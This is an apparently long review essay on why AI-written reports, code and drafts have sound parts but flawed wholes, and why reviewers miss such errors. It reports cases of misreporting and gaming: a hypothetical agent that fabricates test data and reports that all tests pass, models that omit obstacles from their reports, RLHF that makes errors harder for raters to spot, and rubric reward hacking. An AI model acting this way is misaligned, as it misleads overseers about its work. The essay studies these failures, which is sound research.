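AI drafts of drug applications can be both too long and incomplete. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) tested a system based on GPT-4 Turbo that summarized laboratory and animal studies for two applications to test new drugs in people. The system produced each set of drafts in under four hours, compared with an estimated 100 hours for human writers. An experienced regulatory writer scored the drafts above 89% for correctness in every section. For emphasis, meaning whether the critical findings stand out, the toxicology sections scored 7% in one application and 37% in the other. The drafts were three to five times as long as an expert's, mostly because they described methods at length, yet 35% of the summaries lacked essential details of study design.

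Eser and colleagues report no critical regulatory errors, but their own findings cast doubt on that. They defined such errors in advance, giving as an example the omission of a mandatory analysis of the doses used in animal studies, and every draft omitted that analysis. The study also relied on one assessor and a 2024 model, and employees of the company that sells the system took part in it.

### An agent's report on its own work

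A coding agent usually ends a task with a short report, which a busy reviewer may read before the code or instead of it. Suppose an agent has to test a program that imports customer records, but the file of records is missing. The agent makes up ten records, runs the tests on them, and reports that the import works and all tests pass. Both statements may be true of the ten records, but the reviewer doesn't learn that nobody has tried the program on real data.

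OpenAI found omissions of this kind when it tested its newest models in November 2026. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. But on two, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions, so at least part of the problem is evidently that the models don't report obstacles by default.

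### Slides, interfaces and images

Illustrated reports allow a rough comparison between the quality of single figures and the quality of their arrangement. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI systems 100 research tasks that called for charts and images, and eight of the systems produced illustrated reports. It scored the individual figures and, separately, how well each report arranged its figures as a set. The eight systems averaged 86 out of 100 for single figures and 66 for arrangement. Each of them scored lower on arrangement, by 9 to 28 points.

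That pattern fits the idea that AI systems make better parts than wholes, but it is weak evidence because the two scores measure different things. Much of the score for single figures comes from technical properties, such as sharpness and contrast, which are easy to get right. The score for arrangement covers layout but also the number and variety of figures, so a report can lose points for having too few. An AI model, GPT-5.2, did most of the judging. It also scored the texts lower on whether the cited sources supported the claims (15 to 69) than on freedom from contradictions (76 to 92).

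*TVIR* does not score crowding separately, so the belief that AI tools make slides more crowded still rests mostly on practitioners' impressions. The long drug-application drafts show that AI systems can produce too much text, but slides are different because readers see the elements side by side, and the elements' sizes and positions indicate what matters.

An interface has to work across screens as well as within each one. An app might put the "Save" button at the top right of one page and the bottom left of the next. Each page looks tidy in a screenshot, and the problem only shows when someone uses the app and has to hunt for the button.

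Pictures also have rules that apply to the whole, and geometry makes some of them exact. In a photograph of a sunny street, straight lines drawn from the tip of each shadow through the top of the object that casts it all meet at a single point or run parallel, because the sun's rays are almost parallel. In a generated picture, a lamppost and a cyclist might each have a believable shadow even though no single sun could cast both. Perspective can make shadows point in different directions in a real photograph too, so a viewer may have to draw the lines to be sure. Knowing the rule doesn't show how often image generators break it.

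### Why a faulty report can go unnoticed for longer

Running a program can expose errors that a reader missed. If two files each load the other, the program may crash on startup, and an undeclared setting causes trouble when the code first needs it. Other faults take longer to appear. A missing login check causes no harm until a stranger opens the page, and code that has become hard to change may run perfectly for years. But a programmer who suspects one of these faults can usually test for it.

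A report has no such test, so it can be printed even though its shares of China's households add up to 106%. Software could check that sum and compare names and dates across a document. Checking whether a reply should have asked about pregnancy is much harder to automate, because someone first has to know that the question matters.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, treats this as a basic difference between fields. In patent examination, court filings and peer review, no mechanical check can establish that a document is correct, so a person has to judge it. Naito adds that the reviewer must first work out whether each passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion, because a fact has to be true, an inference plausible and an opinion justified. A thermometer reading doesn't need this step, because everyone already knows it is a temperature.

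People can still discover that a report was bad from its consequences, but these come late and may have other causes. If the manager keeps a product she should have dropped, the losses may take a year to appear. Even then, she may not be able to tell whether the slide misled her or the market changed.

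## Why do AI models make good parts and poor wholes?

Several things could explain why AI models produce sound parts that don't fit together, and more than one may apply to the same report or program. The cause matters for future models because more information should help a model that lacks only that, but might not help one whose training rewarded the wrong thing.

### Missing context

The AI tool that made the manager's slide may have had only a table of sales figures and a request for a slide about the product. Neither indicated that she was deciding whether to keep the product, so the tool had no basis for giving repeat purchases more space than anything else.

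*Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) describes the same mechanism in code. A model fits its answer to the prompt, which may not include the rules that apply to the whole system. The problem can grow over time because people who build software by chatting with a model often don't record the reasons behind the code, so the next person or model has only the code to go on. The article reviews other studies and has no new data.

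Mothukuri and Parizi's experiment is more direct evidence, since undeclared settings disappeared once the models had the files they needed. Even with those files, 72 answers contained 18 other failures, including four clashes between files. The two models also failed differently. Across the whole experiment, GPT-4o produced all 18 cross-file clashes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 22 of the 29 resource failures. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4o did some tasks that Claude didn't. Still, if missing information were the only cause, two models given mostly the same prompts should fail in more similar ways.

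### Early choices that stay

Language models write in order, a word or part of a word at a time, and each new piece depends on the ones before it. Many reports open with a summary, so a model that writes straight through has to summarize findings it hasn't written yet. If the summary lists three risks and a fourth comes up in the analysis, a person can go back and change the summary, but a model writing in a single pass can't. Many current models do reason before they answer, though, and agents can edit files they have already written.

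Agents don't necessarily use that ability. In SlopCodeBench, where agents build a program in stages, Orlanski and colleagues found that the amount of code an agent changed fell from 97% of the program's size in early stages to 30% in late ones. Agents passed the tests for explicitly requested features at 65% of first stages but 36% of final ones, while the average cost of a stage more than doubled.

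These figures fit the idea that agents get stuck with their early choices, but there are other explanations. A new feature is a smaller share of a larger program, so the share of changed code would fall even if agents revised freely. The later stages may also be harder. A better test would give some agents a clean version of the program before each stage and compare their results with those of agents that kept their own code. If agents do get stuck, it may be more from habit than inability, given how well Claude Fable 5 redesigned the document editor.

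### Rewards that are quick to calculate

After learning from large amounts of text, most models go through reinforcement learning, in which they produce answers, receive scores, and become more likely to give answers like the ones that scored well. Training needs many scores, so each has to be quick and cheap. A computer can test a program in seconds, but it could take a year to find out whether a slide led to a good decision. Developers therefore use substitutes for real outcomes, such as automated tests, quick human ratings, and rubrics, which are checklists that another AI model applies to each answer.

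All of these can miss errors in the work as a whole. For example, about half of the AI-written changes that passed their tests in METR's study were not good enough to merge. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a good solution that works differently. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. When maintainers reviewed some of the changes that had failed, METR found valid ones for only one of 27 issues.

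### The 2024 experiment on human ratings

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to see. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually relies on an automatic stand-in for human raters because asking people about every answer would cost too much.

The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They rewarded it using a program that imitated human ratings, either general preferences between chatbots' answers or ratings of arguments for this task. They trained a second model to write short programs and rewarded it when the programs passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

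Then 35 people hired online had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether the work came from before or after the training. The training barely improved the models' true accuracy, but people approved more of the work produced after it and made more mistakes judging that work.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong work judged correct |
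|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Before training, incorrect programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, some passed all the students' tests. They also had fewer of the mistakes students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

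Later work has cast doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Fluri, Chandna and Carroll examined the experiment's code and reran part of it. They found that the program giving the rewards was never given the passage the questions were about. The model was given only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to determine the right answer, so it could learn to sound convincing but could hardly learn to be correct. About a third of the programming tasks were also cut short.

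They then fixed these problems for the version with general ratings. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to about 50%, the level of guessing. The corrected version also used a newer model that reasoned before answering. When they kept that model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near 50%, so most of the gain seems to come from seeing the full text. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions.

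The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers after training, so training can make a model's errors harder to spot. But the experiment is poor evidence about whether ordinary training has this effect, or how large the effect would be. Fluri and colleagues still consider the general risk real. A rater who can't check an answer, whether because of a bug or a three-minute time limit, can only reward it for seeming right.

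### Rubrics that add up points

Experiments from 2026 give better evidence that scoring answers piece by piece can make them worse as a whole. Most rubrics add up points:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ᵢ is that criterion's weight. An answer can therefore make up for missing the most important point by meeting several minor ones.

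Suppose a rubric for a question about a baby's fever has six criteria of equal weight, in two groups. Three concern urgency (ask the baby's age, ask about warning signs, say when to go to hospital) and three concern care at home (fluids, clothing, checking the temperature). One answer meets all three urgency criteria and none of the others, and scores 3/6. Another meets two from each group but doesn't say when to go to hospital, and scores 4/6. If a group counts only when the answer meets all of its criteria, the first answer still scores 3/6, but the second scores 0.

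*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this kind of change by training small models on medical questions. With the usual sum, a model's score for covering the rubric's criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctors' separate criteria for getting the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

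When the researchers grouped the same criteria without changing their wording, the model recovered about a third of the loss. Making its answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. This is good evidence that adding up the criteria caused some of the damage. It doesn't explain everything, since even the researchers' full method, which also voids a group for faults such as delaying urgent care, reached only 36.8. The damage also didn't appear in every field. In writing and dialogue, two AI judges who saw no rubric preferred the model trained on sums, and in science they disagreed.

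Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar reversal. Three AI judges compared a model's medical answers before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The AI models that gave the rewards also mistook a part for the whole. In about a third of the cases where they wrongly gave credit, the criterion asked for two things and the answer contained only one.

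Both studies used small open models and AI judges, so they don't show how much this affects the leading commercial models, whose developers may use different rewards.

### What a check for part-level errors leaves behind

Checking the parts also changes which errors remain. Suppose that of 100 drafts, 20 have a part-level error, 20 have a whole-level error and 60 have none. Suppose also that a check catches 90% of the part-level errors and 10% of the whole-level ones, and never rejects a good draft.

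| Type of draft | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 60 | 60 |
| Part-level error | 20 | 2 |
| Whole-level error | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The check is useful because it cuts the share of faulty drafts from 40% to 25%. But whole-level errors make up 18 of the 20 remaining faults, up from half at the start. Even if the check caught 50% of the whole-level errors, they would make up 10 of the 12 remaining faults.

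Now suppose a developer trains a new model on the 80 drafts that passed, and the new model's drafts contain errors at the same rates as those 80. Part-level errors then occur in 2.5% of its drafts and whole-level errors in 22.5%. If these drafts go through the same check, only 0.3% of those that pass have a part-level error, but 21% have a whole-level error. Anyone who inspects the parts now finds almost nothing wrong, while whole-level errors are about as common as they were at the start.

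This can happen without anyone, including the model, intending to deceive. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study fit the pattern, with fewer of the errors that people looked for, but they were still wrong. The catch rates in the example are invented, however, and real training doesn't copy the drafts so exactly. If a developer also rewarded work whose parts fit together, both kinds of error could become rarer.

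### A pull towards adding

It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could be bloated, misleading or beside the point. Mahmoud and colleagues classified almost 13,000 rubric criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% depended on whether the content was true or on leaving something out. The imbalance was smaller in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with doctor-written criteria, where the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%.

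The trained model's answers changed accordingly. On a seven-point scale, judges who didn't see the rubric rated them 1.07 points higher for completeness but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. This doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train another model with the weights changed.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the incentive more directly. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming an extra item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. A model that replaced its main advice with a few medical terms could therefore score higher.

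Tests may create a similar incentive in coding. Removing a duplicated function leaves the test results unchanged at best, and makes them worse if something else depended on it. The growing duplication in agents' code in SlopCodeBench fits this explanation, but it doesn't show how developers trained those agents.

Developers might make answers less crowded by penalizing length, as some HealthBench evaluations of the leading models already do. But shortening the medical model's answers did little to improve them, which suggests that a short answer can still miss the point.

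### Seeing the finished page

A slide can also go wrong because the model that made it can't judge how it looks. Some AI tools produce slides as code that sets each element's position and size. If the model never receives an image of the result, it lacks information, like a programmer who can't see the other files. Even with an image, it still has to notice that a label covers part of a chart or that all five charts are equally prominent.

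Models still make mistakes with simple images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all models, and more reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

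The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so its mix of errors depends partly on which questions they tried. The 73% therefore doesn't mean that vision causes most AI errors in general.

Two other tests had similar results. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. In *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, the most common error was misreading or wrongly reconstructing the image.

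But models do better than people at some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 94% on questions about the relative positions of objects, such as which was closer, while people scored 87%. On questions that depended on a distance, such as how many objects were near another, GPT-6 Astra scored 86% and people scored 71%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

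None of these four tests checks whether a model can tell if a page is crowded or if its main point stands out. How accurately a model counts mugs may not predict how clear its slides are. Poor perception is therefore the least established of these causes.

### Whether more context and better agents will solve it

More context helps when the missing information is in a file. In the rerun of the 2024 experiment, the same model stayed near chance with shortened passages and reached 72% with full ones. An agent that can search a project should also avoid many of the undeclared settings and mismatched names that earlier models produced.

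Newer agents do not always write better-organized code, though. In SlopCodeBench, average erosion (the share of a program's complexity in its most complicated functions) fell from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5. But erosion rose from 0.70 to 0.76 over three versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.7, while the share of explicitly requested features that worked also rose. So a model can get better at the parts while the structure of its code stays the same or gets worse. The lower erosion in GPT 5.5 shows that this isn't inevitable, but the improvement may not have lasted, since the later GPT 6 Astra scored at least 0.56.

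METR's comparison of tests with maintainers' judgments has mixed results too. Across five models from 2024 and 2025, test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than the share of changes that maintainers would accept. The trend is weak, though, and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the models that were the best at their release.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes hardly grew, but many more of the rejected changes passed the tests and failed only on code quality. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly in code quality.

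So better agents will probably remove many contradictions, especially where they can search for the conflicting parts or run the program. Unneeded material and missing points may last longer if training keeps rewarding additions. Some necessary context also isn't in any file. An agent with access to all the company's documents might still miss that the manager was deciding whether to drop the product, unless it asked her.

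## Why do reviewers overlook such errors?

A reviewer may approve a bad report because nothing looks wrong, or because something looks odd but not odd enough to mention. Psychologists separate these failures with signal detection theory, which distinguishes sensitivity, how well a person can tell bad work from good, from the criterion, how much evidence the person needs before calling something bad. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair output from AI.

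### Seeing a fault and being ready to object

Researchers calculate both quantities from two rates. *H* is the share of faulty items that a reviewer flags, and *F* is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags by mistake. Sensitivity (*d′*) and the criterion (*c*) are

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A higher *d′* means the reviewer is better at telling flawed work from sound work, and a higher *c* means the reviewer is less inclined to object.

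Suppose a reviewer checks 100 faulty reports and 100 sound ones. The invented figures below show two ways polish could make the results worse.

| Reports | Faulty ones flagged | Sound ones flagged | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly written | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Polished, so the reviewer is slower to object | 50 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Polished, so the faults are harder to see | 69 | 31 | 1 | 0 |

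More faulty reports get through in both cases, but the remedies differ. A reviewer who has become slow to object may only need a warning to expect errors. With the old criterion restored, this person would again flag 84 faulty reports and 16 sound ones. If the faults are harder to see, a reviewer given the same warning would have to flag 50 sound reports to catch 84 faulty ones. Giving this reviewer more information, such as the figures behind the report, would help more. A test has to include sound work as well as faulty work, because the number of misses alone can't show which remedy a reviewer needs.

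### Polish no longer takes effort

Clumsy prose and messy code used to be a sign to reviewers that the thinking behind them might be careless too. In the blog post *Academic Reviewing Is Not Fun Anymore*, a reviewer recalls being able to tell a bad paper by how it looked, but says that every manuscript now looks plausible and judging the method takes longer. This is one person's impression, but economists have measured a similar change in job applications.

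Economists call a sign like good writing a costly signal. It is informative as long as capable people can produce it with less effort than others can. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for single tasks. Before AI writing tools were common, tailoring an application to the job by one more standard deviation raised the chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less did. Most bids were between $30 and $250. Tailoring also predicted who would finish the job. After the tools became common, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success. In a simulation where applications revealed nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

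People can adapt when a cue stops working. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website around April 2023, when it gave some workers a tool that writes applications. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52%. The drop began in the first month and was larger among experienced employers. Employers gave more weight to workers' records instead. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion, so the harm in the simulation may not have occurred, at least in those first months. However, an employer on the site sees about 50 applications for a typical job and can quickly notice that they sound alike, while a manager who reads two reports a month may take much longer to notice such a change.

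The evidence from science is harder to interpret. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Papers with longer words and sentences were more likely to be published later if they showed no signs of AI assistance, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern. Complex writing is therefore now associated with lower quality in AI-assisted papers, but quality here is measured by reviewers' own judgments, so the reviewers weren't generally fooled by it. Complex writing also isn't the same as polished writing, and the researchers had to guess from the abstracts which authors had used AI.

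*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analyzed 69,209 health informatics articles and concluded that AI assistance is not simply a marker of lower quality either.

Some experts do notice when a fluent paper fails as a whole. In a discussion under Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, the philosophy editor Kenny Easwaran describes suspected AI papers that set up a formal system and never use it, or promise an argument that never comes. Only one of about a dozen seemed promising enough to send to a referee. But editors can't count the AI papers they didn't suspect.

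### Text that is easy to read

People tend to believe statements that are easy to take in. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on repetition. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes the original experiment from 1977, in which students rated 60 statements, some of them repeated, in three sessions two weeks apart. People in such experiments judge repeated statements truer than new ones. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for truth. According to *CogBias* (2026), the effect averages half a standard deviation and persists even when people know that a statement is false.

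Two experiments used AI text, which is closer to a well-written report than repeated trivia is. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, had 81 people rate accurate and fabricated summaries. Without further help, they gave the fabricated ones 6.28 on average and the accurate ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. So they couldn't tell true from false, but this doesn't show that smooth writing was the reason, because the experiment didn't include clumsier versions of the same summaries.

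In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers compared scientific text about artificial sweeteners with versions that had passed through a long chain of AI models. They found the later versions more credible, whether the original was cautious or assertive. They also thought the later versions' level of confidence was more appropriate, with average ratings rising from 3.72 to 4.74 for the cautious text and from 3.65 to 4.41 for the assertive one. But readers of the rewritten text were no more inclined to use artificial sweeteners. Ease of reading may not be the only cause of these judgments, because rewriting can also change what a text contains.

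Zhang and colleagues also show why a general warning may not be enough. They cite experiments in which AI labels made people doubt headlines, including true ones, which suggests that a label mostly changes the criterion. Their own study also tested an indicator of how many claims in a summary had support. With it, people rated accurate summaries 4.15 points higher than fabricated ones. The researchers ensured that the indicator was always right, so this is a best case for giving reviewers more information.

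### Machines that are usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition that covers both missing a problem because the machine didn't report it and following wrong advice (over-compliance). In a related failure, complacency, people monitor a machine too little.

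*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, reports that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and practice alone doesn't remove it. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Reliable machines seem to make people worse at noticing failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more of a system's failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

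Much of this research comes from fields such as aviation, where people watch instruments and respond to alerts. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied work closer to reviewing AI output. Its 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a defect that caused no visible failure. People were often very confident when they missed these silent defects.

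Some reviewers did check the work, but they ran generic checks that couldn't expose the defect or misread evidence of it. Telling them to be more careful might only have led to more of the same checks, so low sensitivity seems to be at least part of the problem.

Readily accepting an AI's output can also be sensible. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that when an AI is more accurate than a person, the person does better by taking more of its advice, sometimes even if they can hardly tell good advice from bad. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, a person who accepts everything will be right 95% of the time. But this comparison counts all mistakes equally, and one missing login check may do more harm than twenty needless objections. A reviewer who accepts everything also catches none of the AI's errors.

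### Errors that seldom occur

When a machine is usually right, its errors are rare, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

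Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same difference among specialists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's 14 radiologists. About 1% of cases there had cancer at the time, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were found by all six.

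The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic than in the test session, 20% compared with 27%, although that difference could be chance. With these rates, the formulas above give a criterion of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the test session, so the radiologists were less willing to call for further examination in the clinic. Their sensitivity was also lower there, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8. The two settings differed in other ways besides the number of cancers, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from rarity.

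Across many experiments, rarity mainly affects the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher on average, while sensitivity didn't reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the largest effects came from small studies. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Reviewers of reports seldom find out that quickly, so they may be less affected.

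Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a competing explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked the attention of 60 people during a search and attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. If they are right, a break might help a reviewer more than a warning would.

People are also more likely to miss the kinds of targets that rarely appear. In a baggage-screening game described by the Association for Psychological Science in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who finds typos every day might still miss a kind of contradiction that comes up once a year.

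More accurate work can leave fewer errors after review even if the reviewer becomes worse at finding them. In the early experiment, when there were 50 targets per 100 images, people missed 7% of them, or 3.5. When there was only one target per 100 images, they missed it 30% of the time, an average of 0.3. The cost of finding each error may still rise. Naito cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate.

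These experiments all used images with a target in one place, so we can only guess whether the results hold for two conflicting figures on different pages of an AI-written report. Rarity also can't explain why reviewers miss errors where errors are common, as they were in the AI-written code that maintainers reviewed for METR.

### Evidence that isn't on the screen

Even an attentive and suspicious reviewer needs some noticeable sign of an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this as a precondition for monitoring AI, and points out that badly designed displays, poorly placed cues and too little time can all keep a reviewer from noticing such signs.

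An omission gives no such cue, as with the AI draft that offered a patient with nausea only advice about diet. A draft may even make the omission harder to notice. A doctor writing from scratch has to ask what could be causing the nausea, but one who starts with a draft may check only whether its advice is sound. This resembles missing a problem because the machine didn't report it. The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were similarly hard to notice because participants had to produce the evidence themselves, for example by trying the right input.

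Sometimes the cue exists but the display leaves it out. A pull request, for example, doesn't show login checks in files it leaves unchanged. The reviewer can open those files, but needs a reason to. Slides have the same problem if the reviewer sees them one at a time, since a figure on slide 3 and a conflicting figure on slide 17 never appear together.

In these cases the problem is sensitivity. Even a reviewer ready to object to anything could have no grounds for objecting to this page. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. Some wrote that plausible AI code is hard to check without reliable knowledge of the project. Their answers support this explanation but don't measure how many errors the display hides.

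### Nobody who can explain the work

A reviewer who doesn't understand a choice can ask the author about it. If a page has no login check, the colleague who wrote it may say they forgot it or explain that the whole site already requires a login. If a coding agent wrote the page, the person who submitted it may not know why the check is missing. The reviewer can ask the agent, but will then have to check its explanation too.

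Knowing the author also helps a reviewer decide where to look. A newcomer's change to a difficult part of the program deserves more attention than a routine edit by the person who built that part. When a pull request came from AI, the practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey put less weight on the author's record and familiarity with the code, and more on the expertise of the person who prompted the AI. Unclear ownership made 29.3% of them pause over AI-written pull requests, compared with 14.6% for human-written ones.

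Reviewers may also put less effort into comments if they think nobody will learn from them. A philosophy professor quoted by Daily Nous was convinced that a submission was mostly AI-written, and thought that writing comments for its "author" would waste everyone's time.

General distrust of AI may not carry over to the work in front of a reviewer. Automation bias could therefore persist even though 64.9% of practitioners in the survey had less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones. The survey also relied on what people say they do, which may differ from how they review. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which warnings about AI lowered people's trust in the system without reducing their reliance on particular misleading articles.

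### Whether reviewers do better with human work

Most of these causes also apply to work made by people. The radiologists who missed 30% of the cancers were examining X-rays, and the engineers who overlooked the mismatch in the Mars orbiter's units were checking other engineers' work. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes. Labeling a change as human or AI work had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Because changing the label doesn't change the code, this experiment can't show whether AI's errors are harder to see.

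*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors in AI-generated research are harder for reviewers to catch than errors in human research. It gives three reasons: AI errors will look unfamiliar to reviewers, training on human approval favors work that appears correct, and the volume of AI output leaves less time for each piece. These are reasons to expect a difference, but they don't measure it. The experiment on human ratings by Wen and colleagues supports the point about training, but only weakly, because its setup had faults.

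The table shows how far each cause depends on AI and what kind of evidence links it to AI output.

| Cause | Evidence from AI output | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost surface cues | Job applications and scientific papers | Mostly |
| Ease of reading | Two experiments, neither of which isolates ease | No |
| Automation bias and complacency | An experiment with a coding agent, but mostly older research on other machines | Specific to machines, but older than today's AI |
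| Rare errors | Carried over from searches of images | No |
| Omissions | Indirect, from silent defects in code | No |
| Limited display | Practitioners' comments | No |
| No author to question | A survey of practitioners | Partly |

Reviewers' loss of surface cues, such as polish, is mostly specific to AI, but spelling checkers, templates and hired designers had already made polish easier to get. Before AI, teams also had code that nobody could explain, usually because its author had left.

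## How many errors in AI output do reviewers catch?

The share of errors that people catch varies widely from study to study. Doctors in one experiment missed two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts they reviewed, while in another, five out of six doctors removed an invented passage. Researchers can calculate this share in an experiment because they choose the material and know how many errors it contains. Nobody knows the total for published papers and court orders, because an error there stays uncounted until someone notices it.

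### Doctors checking replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies. One patient had signs of a possible blood clot. The other, a child, had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but the draft gave only general advice about stomach viruses.

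PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports on 20 doctors who reviewed four faulty AI-drafted replies. At least 13 doctors missed the error in each draft, and only one doctor caught all four. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors. Between seven and nine doctors sent each draft without changing a word, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. An edited draft is therefore weak evidence that someone has checked its substance.

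The four errors allow a rough comparison between part-level and whole-level errors. A misspelled drug name is wrong by itself, but a reply about stomach viruses could be true in every sentence and still miss the emergency. Fifteen doctors missed the ketoacidosis. Since the overall average was two-thirds, an average of about 13 must have missed each of the other three errors, which include the misspelling. A gap of two doctors could easily be chance. So the experiment gives no sign that the omission was much harder to catch than the typo, but it is too small to rule that out.

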